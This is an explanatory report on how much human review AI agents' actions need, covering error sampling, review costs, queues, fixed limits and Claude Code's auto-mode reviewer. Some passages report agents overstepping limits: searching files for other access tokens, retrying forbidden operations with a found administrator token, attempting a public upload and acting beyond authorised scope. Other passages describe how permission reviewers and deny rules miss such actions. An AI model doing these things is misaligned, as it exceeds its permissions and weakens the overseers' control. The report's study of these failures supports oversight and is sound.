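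How soon the manager discovers the agent's mistake depends partly on who loses by it. A customer who gets $20 too little may write in the next day, while one who gets $20 too much probably won't. If the manager relies on complaints, she will learn about underpayments long before overpayments.

Regular checks can shorten the delay. Suppose an agent decides 600 claims a day, and a clerk checks 30 of them at random and recognises every error. Each wrong decision has a one-in-twenty chance of being checked, so on average the agent will have made twenty wrong decisions by the time the clerk finds the first. That average is the same at any error rate, but the lower the rate, the longer it takes to reach twenty. It takes a little over three days at an error rate of 1%, and about a month at 0.1%.

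A clerk who overlooks errors takes longer, on average, to find the first one. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. A clerk who recognised errors at that rate would find the first one only after about 51 wrong decisions.

### What a sample can establish

A sample can also put an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose the agent has decided 100,000 claims, which takes it about five and a half months, and a clerk checks 300 of them at random without finding an error. If *p* is the true error rate, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when:

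(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

If the error rate were above about 1%, a sample this size would contain no errors less than one time in twenty. The clerk can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. But 1% of 100,000 claims is 1,000 wrong decisions, and the sample can't rule that out. The true number could also be zero.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. When researchers report no harm in a trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly they looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. The manager can ask the same questions about her refunds.

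The 1% limit holds only if the clerk recognises every error in the sample. If the clerk recognises only a share *c* of them, the limit becomes roughly 3/(300 × *c*). If *c* is 39%, the figure from *Looks Fine to Me*, the limit rises to about 2.5%, or 2,500 wrong decisions in 100,000. Each decision must also be clearly right or wrong when the clerk checks it. If the manager and the accountant disagree about small refunds, they will get different error rates from the same sample. And a clerk checking the next morning may pass a payment that turns out to be fraudulent two months later.

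The limit holds only if the clerk also chooses the claims at random from the whole batch, rather than taking the first 300 on a Monday or letting the agent choose which ones to show. With a random sample, it holds even if the errors came in clusters, for example all on one weekend. A sample of past claims is also a poor guide to future ones if the shop has since changed its policy or the developer has updated the model.

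A low limit for all claims can hide a high error rate in one group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that researchers can apply the rule separately to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If only ten of the 300 sampled claims involved gift cards and the agent got all ten right, its error rate on gift cards could still be as high as 26%. (With so few cases, the exact formula works better than dividing three by the sample size.)

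The server agent has the same problem because real attacks are rare. If the engineer finds that it correctly handled all ten attacks in a year, that rules out only failure rates above about 26%, assuming that next year's attacks resemble this year's. The refund agent produces enough cases for a much larger sample, but checking them takes time. To lower the limit from 1% to 0.1%, the clerk would have to find 3,000 correct decisions and no wrong ones, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. A limit of 0.01% would take 1,000 hours.

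## Which decisions should go to a person

If a clerk needs 100 hours to check 3,000 refunds, the shop has to choose which of the agent's decisions a person should check. Escalating a decision (passing it to a person) is worthwhile when that person is likely to prevent more harm than the interruption causes.

### The price of a review

For a single action, a review is worth its cost when:

catch rate × chance of harm × size of loss > reviewer's time + delay

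Suppose one in 1,000 of the server agent's commands would cause a $50,000 loss, and each review costs $3 in time and delay. Without review, the average loss is $50 per command. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful commands prevents $45 of that, a net gain of $42 per review. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had a catch rate of 13.6%, which would reduce the gain to $3.80. Their rate fell to 5% late in long sessions, and at that rate the shop would lose an average of $0.50 per review.

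Reviewers also block good actions. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. The right-hand side of the formula therefore needs another term, the share of good actions blocked × the cost of a wrong block. The table shows the gain or loss per review with that 6% included.

| Catch rate | No wrong blocks | Each wrong block costs $20 | Each wrong block costs $100 |
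|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $42.00 | $40.80 | $36.00 |
| 13.6% | $3.80 | $2.60 | −$2.20 |
| 5% | −$0.50 | −$1.70 | −$6.50 |

The catch rate should also count only what the person catches that other checks miss. In the same experiment, Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of harmful commands, a rate that would cut the average loss here from $50 to $5.50. The testers stopped about 5% of the harmful commands it missed. A person who did equally well here would prevent about $0.28 of loss at a cost of $3.

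DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule for an agent that knows its own chance of being right. It should escalate when:

chance of being right < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If asking a person costs $2 and an error costs $8, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. This assumes the person is always right. If the person would correct only half of the agent's errors, asking prevents half as much loss and the threshold falls to 50%.

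Both rules treat each action separately, so applying them to a group of identical actions means reviewing all or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that feed into later actions, which makes each unreviewed action more costly as the share of unreviewed actions grows. In one of its examples, the expected harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, yet the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. When the harm is 80% of the review cost, the lowest-cost policy is to review nearly all of them. These calculations leave out reviewers' mistakes, which would make review less worthwhile.

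### When reviews have to queue

The $3 estimate also assumes that a reviewer is free. Suppose one reviewer handles an average of 60 cases an hour, and both the arrivals and the handling times are random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time per case in hours, waiting included, is:

1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

At 50 arrivals an hour, a case takes 6 minutes on average, including one minute of review. At 57 arrivals it takes 20 minutes, and at 59 it takes an hour. At 60 or more, the queue keeps growing.

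Each extra case also delays the others. If a minute's delay costs $0.10 per case, delays cost a total of $30 an hour when 50 cases arrive per hour and $114 when 57 arrive. The seven extra cases therefore add an average of $12 each, although the average case's own delay costs only $2. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) divides costs the same way, into a fixed price for each review and a congestion cost that rises with the queue.

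When work is urgent, sending more cases to a person can reduce the number decided in time. If an answer is useless after ten minutes and the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, about 41 cases an hour get a timely answer when 50 arrive, but only about 22 do when 57 arrive. Handling the most urgent cases first would help if the agent can identify them.

A reviewer can shorten the queue by spending less time on each case. At 57 arrivals an hour, cutting the average review from 60 seconds to 54 brings the total time back to 6 minutes. At 100 arrivals an hour, the average review would have to take 33 seconds to meet the same target.

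Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show mathematically why a reviewer might rationally check less when the queue is long. Time spent on one case then delays more of the others, so the best response is to let more of the AI's work through unchecked and to look less closely at the rest. Some of the missed errors return as repairs and make the queue longer.

Long repairs are especially disruptive because waiting time depends on how much handling times vary as well as on their average:

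average wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average handling time

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *c*² measures the variation in handling times. In the example with 50 arrivals, *c*² is 1 and the average wait before review is 5 minutes. If most cases took seconds and a few took a very long time, so that *c*² was 3, the average wait would double to 10 minutes with the same average workload.

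One response is to make the threshold for escalation depend on the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) proves that, in its model, the burden of one more escalation never falls as the queue gets longer. The best policy is to set a maximum queue length for each level of the AI's confidence and escalate only when the queue is shorter than that. At the shop, however, two customers with the same complaint might be treated differently because one wrote at a busy time.

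A backlog of cases waiting for human review can also slow the AI's learning. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies content moderation, where the system learns from reviewers' decisions, which arrive later when there is a backlog.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises converting any escalation percentage into an expected number of cases before adopting it. Escalating 5% of the shop's 600 daily refund claims gives a clerk 30 cases, or an hour's work, while escalating 5% of 100,000 commands gives an engineer 5,000 cases.

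Several agents may also need answers from the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for missing information, ask for it, or work on other parts of the task. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The best question for the person to answer first depends on all the waiting tasks, so no method that scores each agent separately always gives the best order.

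The method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask a person. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the system has the correct probability that a search will succeed.

### A simulation of tired reviewers

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after too many cases. The test used 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An automatic guard, using fixed rules and a language model, scored each action for risk and escalated those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, after which reliability fell by two percentage points per review, to a minimum of 20%.

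| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two thirds. Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from that fatigue. It starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

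The 64% and 72% figures are also not targets for ordinary work, because Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The safest share would probably be much lower in a normal stream of mostly harmless actions.

Even the most tired simulated reviewer stops a fifth of dangerous actions, so escalating a dangerous action is always better than letting it run. The damage comes from escalating harmless actions, which uses up the reviewer's attention before dangerous ones arrive. Escalating less therefore helps only if the guard can distinguish harmless actions from dangerous ones. Turan's guard did this poorly and had to escalate nearly all the harmless actions to catch every dangerous one.

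In another simulation, an attacker hid a malicious action among routine ones. When the reviewer began to tire after 25 reviews, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that escalated 26% kept the attack out until about 100 routine actions had passed.

Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Real people may disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but the results suggest that a reviewer's catch rate depends partly on who decides what counts as dangerous.

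### When nobody knows the odds

The shop also has to know how often harm occurs. With a catch rate of 13.6% and the costs above, a $3 review saves money only if more than about one command in 2,300 is harmful. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the shop would need a record of about 6,800 commands, none of them harmful, by the rule of three. It has no such record for a new agent or a new kind of command.

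Averages can also understate how much a very large loss matters. A 0.1% chance of losing $50,000 costs $50 on average, but losing that much might put a shop with $40,000 in the bank out of business, so the shop could reasonably pay more than $50 to avoid the risk.

Agents tend to be overconfident, so asking them how sure they are is not a reliable way to choose which decisions should go to a person. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work gave the most realistic estimates.

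DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026, on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or label a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. The researchers told the models how accurate such predictions usually were, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. A shop that switched between the two could greatly change how many cases reached its clerks, even with the same instructions.

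When the models didn't receive the accuracy figures, they were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. A model's average estimate of its accuracy can be close to correct even when its estimates for particular types of case are far off. GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one type of loan case and 27 points too high for one type of comment.

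Training can correct the arithmetic. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to work out the expected costs before deciding, it made the right choice in essentially every test. The prompts in those tests stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

Overconfident agents may still be able to identify harder cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence scores were too high to use as probabilities but could help rank cases. If a clerk has an hour a day, the shop could send them the 30 claims with the lowest scores. The shop wouldn't have to estimate any probabilities, but the clerk would still need to check a random sample to find mistakes the agent made with high confidence.

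### Testing the usual candidates

Engineers often use a list of triggers for handing a decision to a person. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should escalate if its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its budget.

Irreversibility is a good reason to escalate an action when the possible loss is large. But the guide's examples of irreversible actions include every email. If the refund agent writes to 600 customers a day and a clerk spends 30 seconds approving each message, the approvals take five hours a day, mostly to prevent mistakes that an apology would fix. An action that the engineer can reverse, such as taking the payments server offline, may still do enough harm to need approval.

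Reading a file can also have permanent consequences. If an agent reads a customer list and sends it to someone else, nobody can take it back. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% of developers were more willing to grant an agent permission if it could only read, but 62% would never let it see sensitive data.

The loss in the formula should also include harm to third parties, such as the stranger on the gym waitlist or a customer wrongly refused a refund. Owners can choose to risk their own files, but they have no right to accept risks on a stranger's behalf. Escalating a refund decision helps only if the reviewer has a reason to consider the customer's interests. A clerk who is judged on how little the shop pays out may repeat the agent's mistake.

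Exceptions to policy are harder to find. Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days and a customer who was in hospital writes on day 31. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can assess a case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) adds that algorithms follow predetermined rules and can't adapt to unusual circumstances as people can.

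That objection is weaker for an agent built on a language model, which can read the customer's explanation and suggest an exception. The manager may still want to decide who can grant exceptions, since each one gives the next customer grounds to ask for another. Having a clerk read every refusal to find the few that deserve an exception would be expensive and tiring. The shop could instead let customers ask for an exception, though some won't know they can.

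People who choose which decisions to keep may keep too many. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The two groups saw slightly different requests, because "allow" and "never" rules had already settled some. Still, most of the unwanted actions that went ahead had a person's approval.

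### Choices with no best answer

Some decisions are difficult even when everyone knows the facts. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice hard when neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Chang describes such options as "on a par", and gives the example of choosing between becoming a physician and becoming an architect.

Philosophers use small improvements to tell a hard choice from a tie. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for architects should make architecture the better choice, so if the choice is still hard after the raise, the careers were not equal.

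Ruth Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and leave them to people. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang argues that forcing a ranking on the options in a hard choice distorts our values. Chang thinks a person can instead commit to one option and thereby make it the better one. According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang regards this ability as a central part of human agency.

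Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that today's agents can identify the hard choices they should escalate. One common design weights each goal and adds up the scores, so it always finds a winner or a tie, even when the choice is hard. Another lists every option that can't be improved on one goal without losing on another. Several options can make that list whether the choice between them is hard, tied or obvious, such as the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A language model can say that a choice is hard, but Wang doesn't think this resolves the problem.

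They also disagree about whether every hard choice needs a person. Chang says the fact that a choice is hard never makes it acceptable to flip a coin. Wang thinks picking at random is fine for a minor choice, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. Wang's view fits better when people have limited attention. If the shop has one replacement kettle and two customers with different but equally persuasive claims to it, the manager needn't spend ten minutes deciding, though she might if the item were a medical device.

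### When the machine is more accurate

People disagree most strongly about decisions that affect someone's rights, such as those on bail, welfare or housing. If a machine is right 99% of the time and an official 95%, having the official decide 10,000 cases would lead to 400 more wrong decisions.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four reasons for a general right to have a person decide: accuracy, the individual's chance to take part and give reasons, the need for reasoned and individual decisions, and wider effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them justifies such a right, and that people should instead have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects privacy, equality and fair procedure. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and the people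 who took over found far fewer.

Huq nonetheless excludes decisions that involve moral judgements, and those with no good measure for a machine to predict. A machine can be more accurate than a person only where there is an agreed right answer. For example, it may predict well who will miss a court date, but that doesn't settle how high the risk must be to justify keeping someone in jail.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms can't yet handle. Relying on data that can be counted may also change what the decision is about. But they acknowledge that people often do badly when they review an algorithm's output, which weakens the case for having an official sign off on every result.

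The best argument for a human decision is that people may be owed a hearing as well as a correct result. Huq recounts how an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when someone investigated. A low average error rate would not have helped her much if nobody had been willing to listen.

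If people can appeal a machine's decisions, officials need to hear only the disputed cases. But Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that appeals can add errors, for example if mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's correctly low grades. If an official who is right 95% of the time hears appeals from 50 people the machine wrongly refused and 500 it rightly refused, the official will correct about 47 mistakes and make 25 new ones. If 1,000 rightly refused people appeal instead of 500, the official will make about 50 new mistakes, slightly more than the number corrected. Hearings may still be worthwhile, but someone has to decide how many extra errors they justify.

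### Plans and single actions

Huq suggests that the argument about human decisions is about when people take part, since people also design the machine and choose what it predicts. Wang describes how researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. When officials choose a policy, they make the difficult choices for thousands of cases at once, such as how much extra travel to accept so that sicker patients elsewhere can get a liver. A program can then rank the patients for each liver without a new human judgement.

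Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single actions, which suggests that people may also contribute more to agents' work when they review plans. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so these rates don't measure how well people spot danger.

A plan also covers many actions, so users could object to plans more often than to single actions even if plans gave them no extra insight. If they objected to 3% of actions at random, they would object to something in 39% of plans of sixteen actions (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). But reviewing one plan would still interrupt a person once instead of sixteen times, and a person can more easily see from a plan that the agent has misunderstood the goal.

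A departure from an approved plan is a better reason to interrupt someone than another routine step, because approving a plan does not cover what the agent does when the plan fails. In one case at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the upload and referred the decision to the user. The user could have read the original plan carefully and approved it with no reason to expect a public upload.

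Some single actions are still worth a person's time. Anthropic made automatic review the default, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The possible loss from such a change may be large enough to justify a slow, careful review by someone who knows the system.

The person also needs a way to say what they are rejecting. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents distinguish between a person refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, if an engineer refuses to let the server agent delete a folder of logs, the agent might try to free the same space by deleting the backups.

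## Limits that work without constant attention

If the server agent's login doesn't allow it to delete backups, the backups are safe even when the agent misunderstands a refusal. Limits like this work at three in the morning and on the six-hundredth refund of the day because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. People still have to choose the limits beforehand, and each one has drawbacks and leaves some cases uncovered.

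### Narrow credentials and separate systems

A credential is a password, key or token that lets an agent use another system. A shop can give its refund agent a credential that only allows it to read orders and pay refunds. The agent then can't change prices or export the customer list, even if it misreads an instruction. Narrow credentials need upkeep, because someone has to work out what access each task needs, and legitimate work stops whenever a credential is too narrow. A manager in a hurry may be tempted to give the agent access to everything at once.

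A narrow credential doesn't prevent mistakes within its scope, such as a refund to the wrong customer. It also fails if the agent can reach a broader credential. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the computer's files and settings for other access tokens.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written rules with an enforced gate, a program that refuses destructive requests. One agent tried a forbidden operation with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate refused seven times, because it blocked the operation whatever the credential. Such attempts were rare. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, and agents with neutral instructions and no gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. But at that last rate, an agent that runs hundreds of times a day would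 cross a boundary often.

Separate test and live systems let an agent try a change where a mistake can't hurt customers. The shop has to pay for the second system and keep it similar enough to the first that a successful test shows the change is likely to work live. The separation fails if the agent can reach the live system from the test one, as apparently happened at PocketOS. Closing off the test system completely is safer, but Anthropic calls such sandboxes high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Some work can only be done on the live system, such as isolating a server that is under attack.

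### Caps, backups, stops and records

A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose before anyone notices:

largest loss = daily cap × days until discovery

Suppose the shop normally refunds $12,000 a day and sets a daily cap of $15,000. If the agent starts paying the wrong people and nobody notices for a week, the shop can lose up to $105,000. A cap on single payments adds little if the agent can split a large refund into several small ones. Caps also delay honest claims when there are unusually many, for example after a faulty batch of kettles.

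For urgent work, a cap can limit how many actions an agent takes. If the server agent is allowed to isolate at most three machines at a time, it can't take the whole shop offline when it mistakes a new backup program for an attack. But if a real attack starts on five machines at once, two of them stay connected until an engineer steps in.

Delayed deletion keeps deleted data in a holding area for a set time, and works only if the agent can't empty that area. A backup is independent if the credential that can destroy the original can't change or delete the copy. Both take up storage, and both keep customer data that the shop meant to delete. Restoring from a nightly backup also loses any changes made since midnight. If the shop keeps copies for 30 days and the agent corrupts addresses for 40 days before anyone notices, every copy will contain corrupted addresses.

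An automatic stop halts the agent when some measurement passes a threshold. The shop could stop the refund agent if it pays out three times its usual hourly total. That rule would miss an agent that wrongly refuses every claim, because its payouts fall, so the shop also needs a minimum. Neither threshold would catch an agent that gets 1% of claims wrong. A stop can also do damage by interrupting work halfway, for instance after the server agent has taken traffic off one machine but before sending it to another. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework therefore responds in stages. It slows the agent down, then cuts it off from sensitive systems, and shuts it down only in critical cases. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running the stop switch on a separate layer that the agent can't tamper with.

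A complete record lets the shop find and repair every case that an error affected, though it doesn't prevent errors by itself. The harness should write the record, since agents' own reports are often wrong, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. Google warns that such logs can contain private messages and other sensitive values, which makes them worth stealing. They are also useless if nobody looks at them. OpenAI has suggested giving users a ledger of what the agent did, so that they can check its work without approving each step.

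*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing an agent system's permitted actions and human checkpoints into one specification, which separate software enforces. The prototype shows that the main mechanisms can run, but not how much harm they would prevent.

### How auto mode reviews actions

Fixed limits can't settle every case, because the same command may be right in one task and harmful in another. Claude Code's automatic review, called auto mode, leaves such actions to a second AI model, here called the reviewer. It began as an optional research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order in which it handles an action:

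1. The user's fixed rules apply first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it, or require a person's approval.
2. With a few exceptions, the agent may read files and edit those in the project folder without review.
3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic withheld the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and withheld the contents so that hostile text on a web page can't influence the reviewer. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

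The review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a slower check in which the model reasons before it decides. By default, the review blocks actions such as running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data outside, changing live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and destroying files that existed before the session.

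A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. To authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, the user has to say something like "force-push this branch"; "clean up the repo" isn't enough. Anthropic has since added hard denials, which apply even if the user asks for the action.

After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March 2026, reaching either threshold ended a run if no user was present. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working in such runs, but the blocked action doesn't run. Only blocked actions count toward these thresholds, so dangerous actions that get past the reviewer won't trigger them.

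Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will enforce it. However, the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for users who need a guarantee. Even a fixed rule can miss a command, because it matches the way the command is written. In Anthropic's example, a rule that requires approval for commands beginning "git push" misses the same command with an option between the two words.

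### What the reviewer misses

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for employees. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

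The company has since begun giving the reviewer information about whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether an upload's destination is public or private. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system before and after a round of changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These were artificial attacks designed to find weaknesses, so neither figure can be compared with the 17%.

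Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The models' own resistance explains most of that result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off.

In an independent test using 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, far more than the 17% Anthropic reported. They attribute the difference to the harder requests and to edits of project files, which skip the reviewer but can have the same effect as a dangerous command.

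Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same requests on newer versions of three products. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files without saying to delete only the user's own.

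The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. An engineer who writes them from memory will leave some out.

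Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. In Claude Code, switching the reviewer to Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because that model refused to carry out the slower check and the product treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

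Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes personally. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, and one of them goes back to approving each action when the work affects other teams.

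### Judging effects instead of commands

Reading a command doesn't reveal the danger in a script that the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. Caper then gives an AI reviewer a short report of what changed, which protected files the command read and where it tried to connect. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

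To test Caper, the researchers hid harmful code inside tools that a user had asked an agent to run. They paired each of the 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless one that used the same request and command. The reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the report and 1.0% with it. With the report, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. In Claude Code, replacing the built-in reviewer with Caper cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both reviewers ran on the same OpenAI model, so the 62.7% doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic supplies it.

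Checking beforehand also worked better than undoing mistakes afterwards. In a rival system that showed the agent its changes and let it reverse them, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. In 36 of the 102 runs, the agent never used the undo function, and 33 of those runs ended badly. On another benchmark that included leaked passwords, the undo system did no better than having no approval, partly because nobody can take back a password after it is sent.

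Caper added about half a second to each approved command and little to the cost, so it could suit the server agent's routine work. But it covers only shell commands whose effects stay inside the copy. The shop can't rehearse a bank transfer this way unless the bank offers a test system. A malicious tool could also detect the trial run and do nothing harmful until the run ended.

### Better uses of human attention

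Automatic limits leave people with fewer decisions, so they can consider each one more carefully. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list ways to help people do this. They drew most of these measures from earlier research and tested none of them on people who supervise agents. The table gives the best evidence described so far for the main measures.

| Measure | At the shop | Evidence |
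|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | The clerk decides a claim before seeing the agent's decision | Tested with AI advice. People in a hurry followed less poor advice but took longer |
| Planted errors | The manager slips known mistakes into the clerk's queue | Tested in visual searches. People found more rare targets |
| Breaks | The clerk stops after half an hour | Tested on people watching a dial. Attention declined less |
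| Approving plans | The manager approves the method for sorting the day's claims | Indirect. Users reject more plans than single actions |
| Reviewing related actions together | The clerk sees all the day's kettle refunds on one screen | Proposal, with indirect support from a survey of developers |
| Rotation | Clerks alternate between reviewing and other work | Proposal |
| Regular practice without AI | Clerks decide some claims alone | Proposal |

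Reviewing actions in batches suits repetitive work, because a clerk who sees thirty similar refunds side by side can spot the odd one out. If the agent has already paid them, the review comes too late to stop a mistake, so the shop would have to hold the payments until the end of the day.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measuring how well people oversee agents. A manager could check whether clerks spend less time on each claim while approving just as many, or whether they ask for more information when the sums are larger. The second check is a new proposal by the researchers. They warn that people may try to improve their scores rather than their oversight, for example by leaving a claim open on the screen without reading it. They also recommend that reviewers shouldn't benefit from approving the agent's work or have to meet speed targets. Even safeguards that work may be unpopular,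 since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

Some products already vary how closely a person must be involved. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand a proposed action back to a person, who may change its details. For example, a clerk could correct a refund from $400 to $40 without rejecting it and explaining why.

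### When a machine reviews a machine

People write the rules that an automatic reviewer applies, but the person relying on it may not know or control all of them. Anthropic writes auto mode's built-in rules, and companies and individual users can add their own in ordinary English. According to Anthropic, an employee's personal exception can override some of the employer's blocks. A company that wants a limit its engineers can't loosen needs a hard denial or a fixed deny rule in its centrally managed settings. When the review runs on Anthropic's servers, the built-in rules may also differ from the ones users can print out and read.

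Someone also has to decide how many misses are acceptable. In Anthropic's March test, the quick check alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a programmer working on a draft. A shop with live payments might accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses, and can move in that direction by adding its own blocks.

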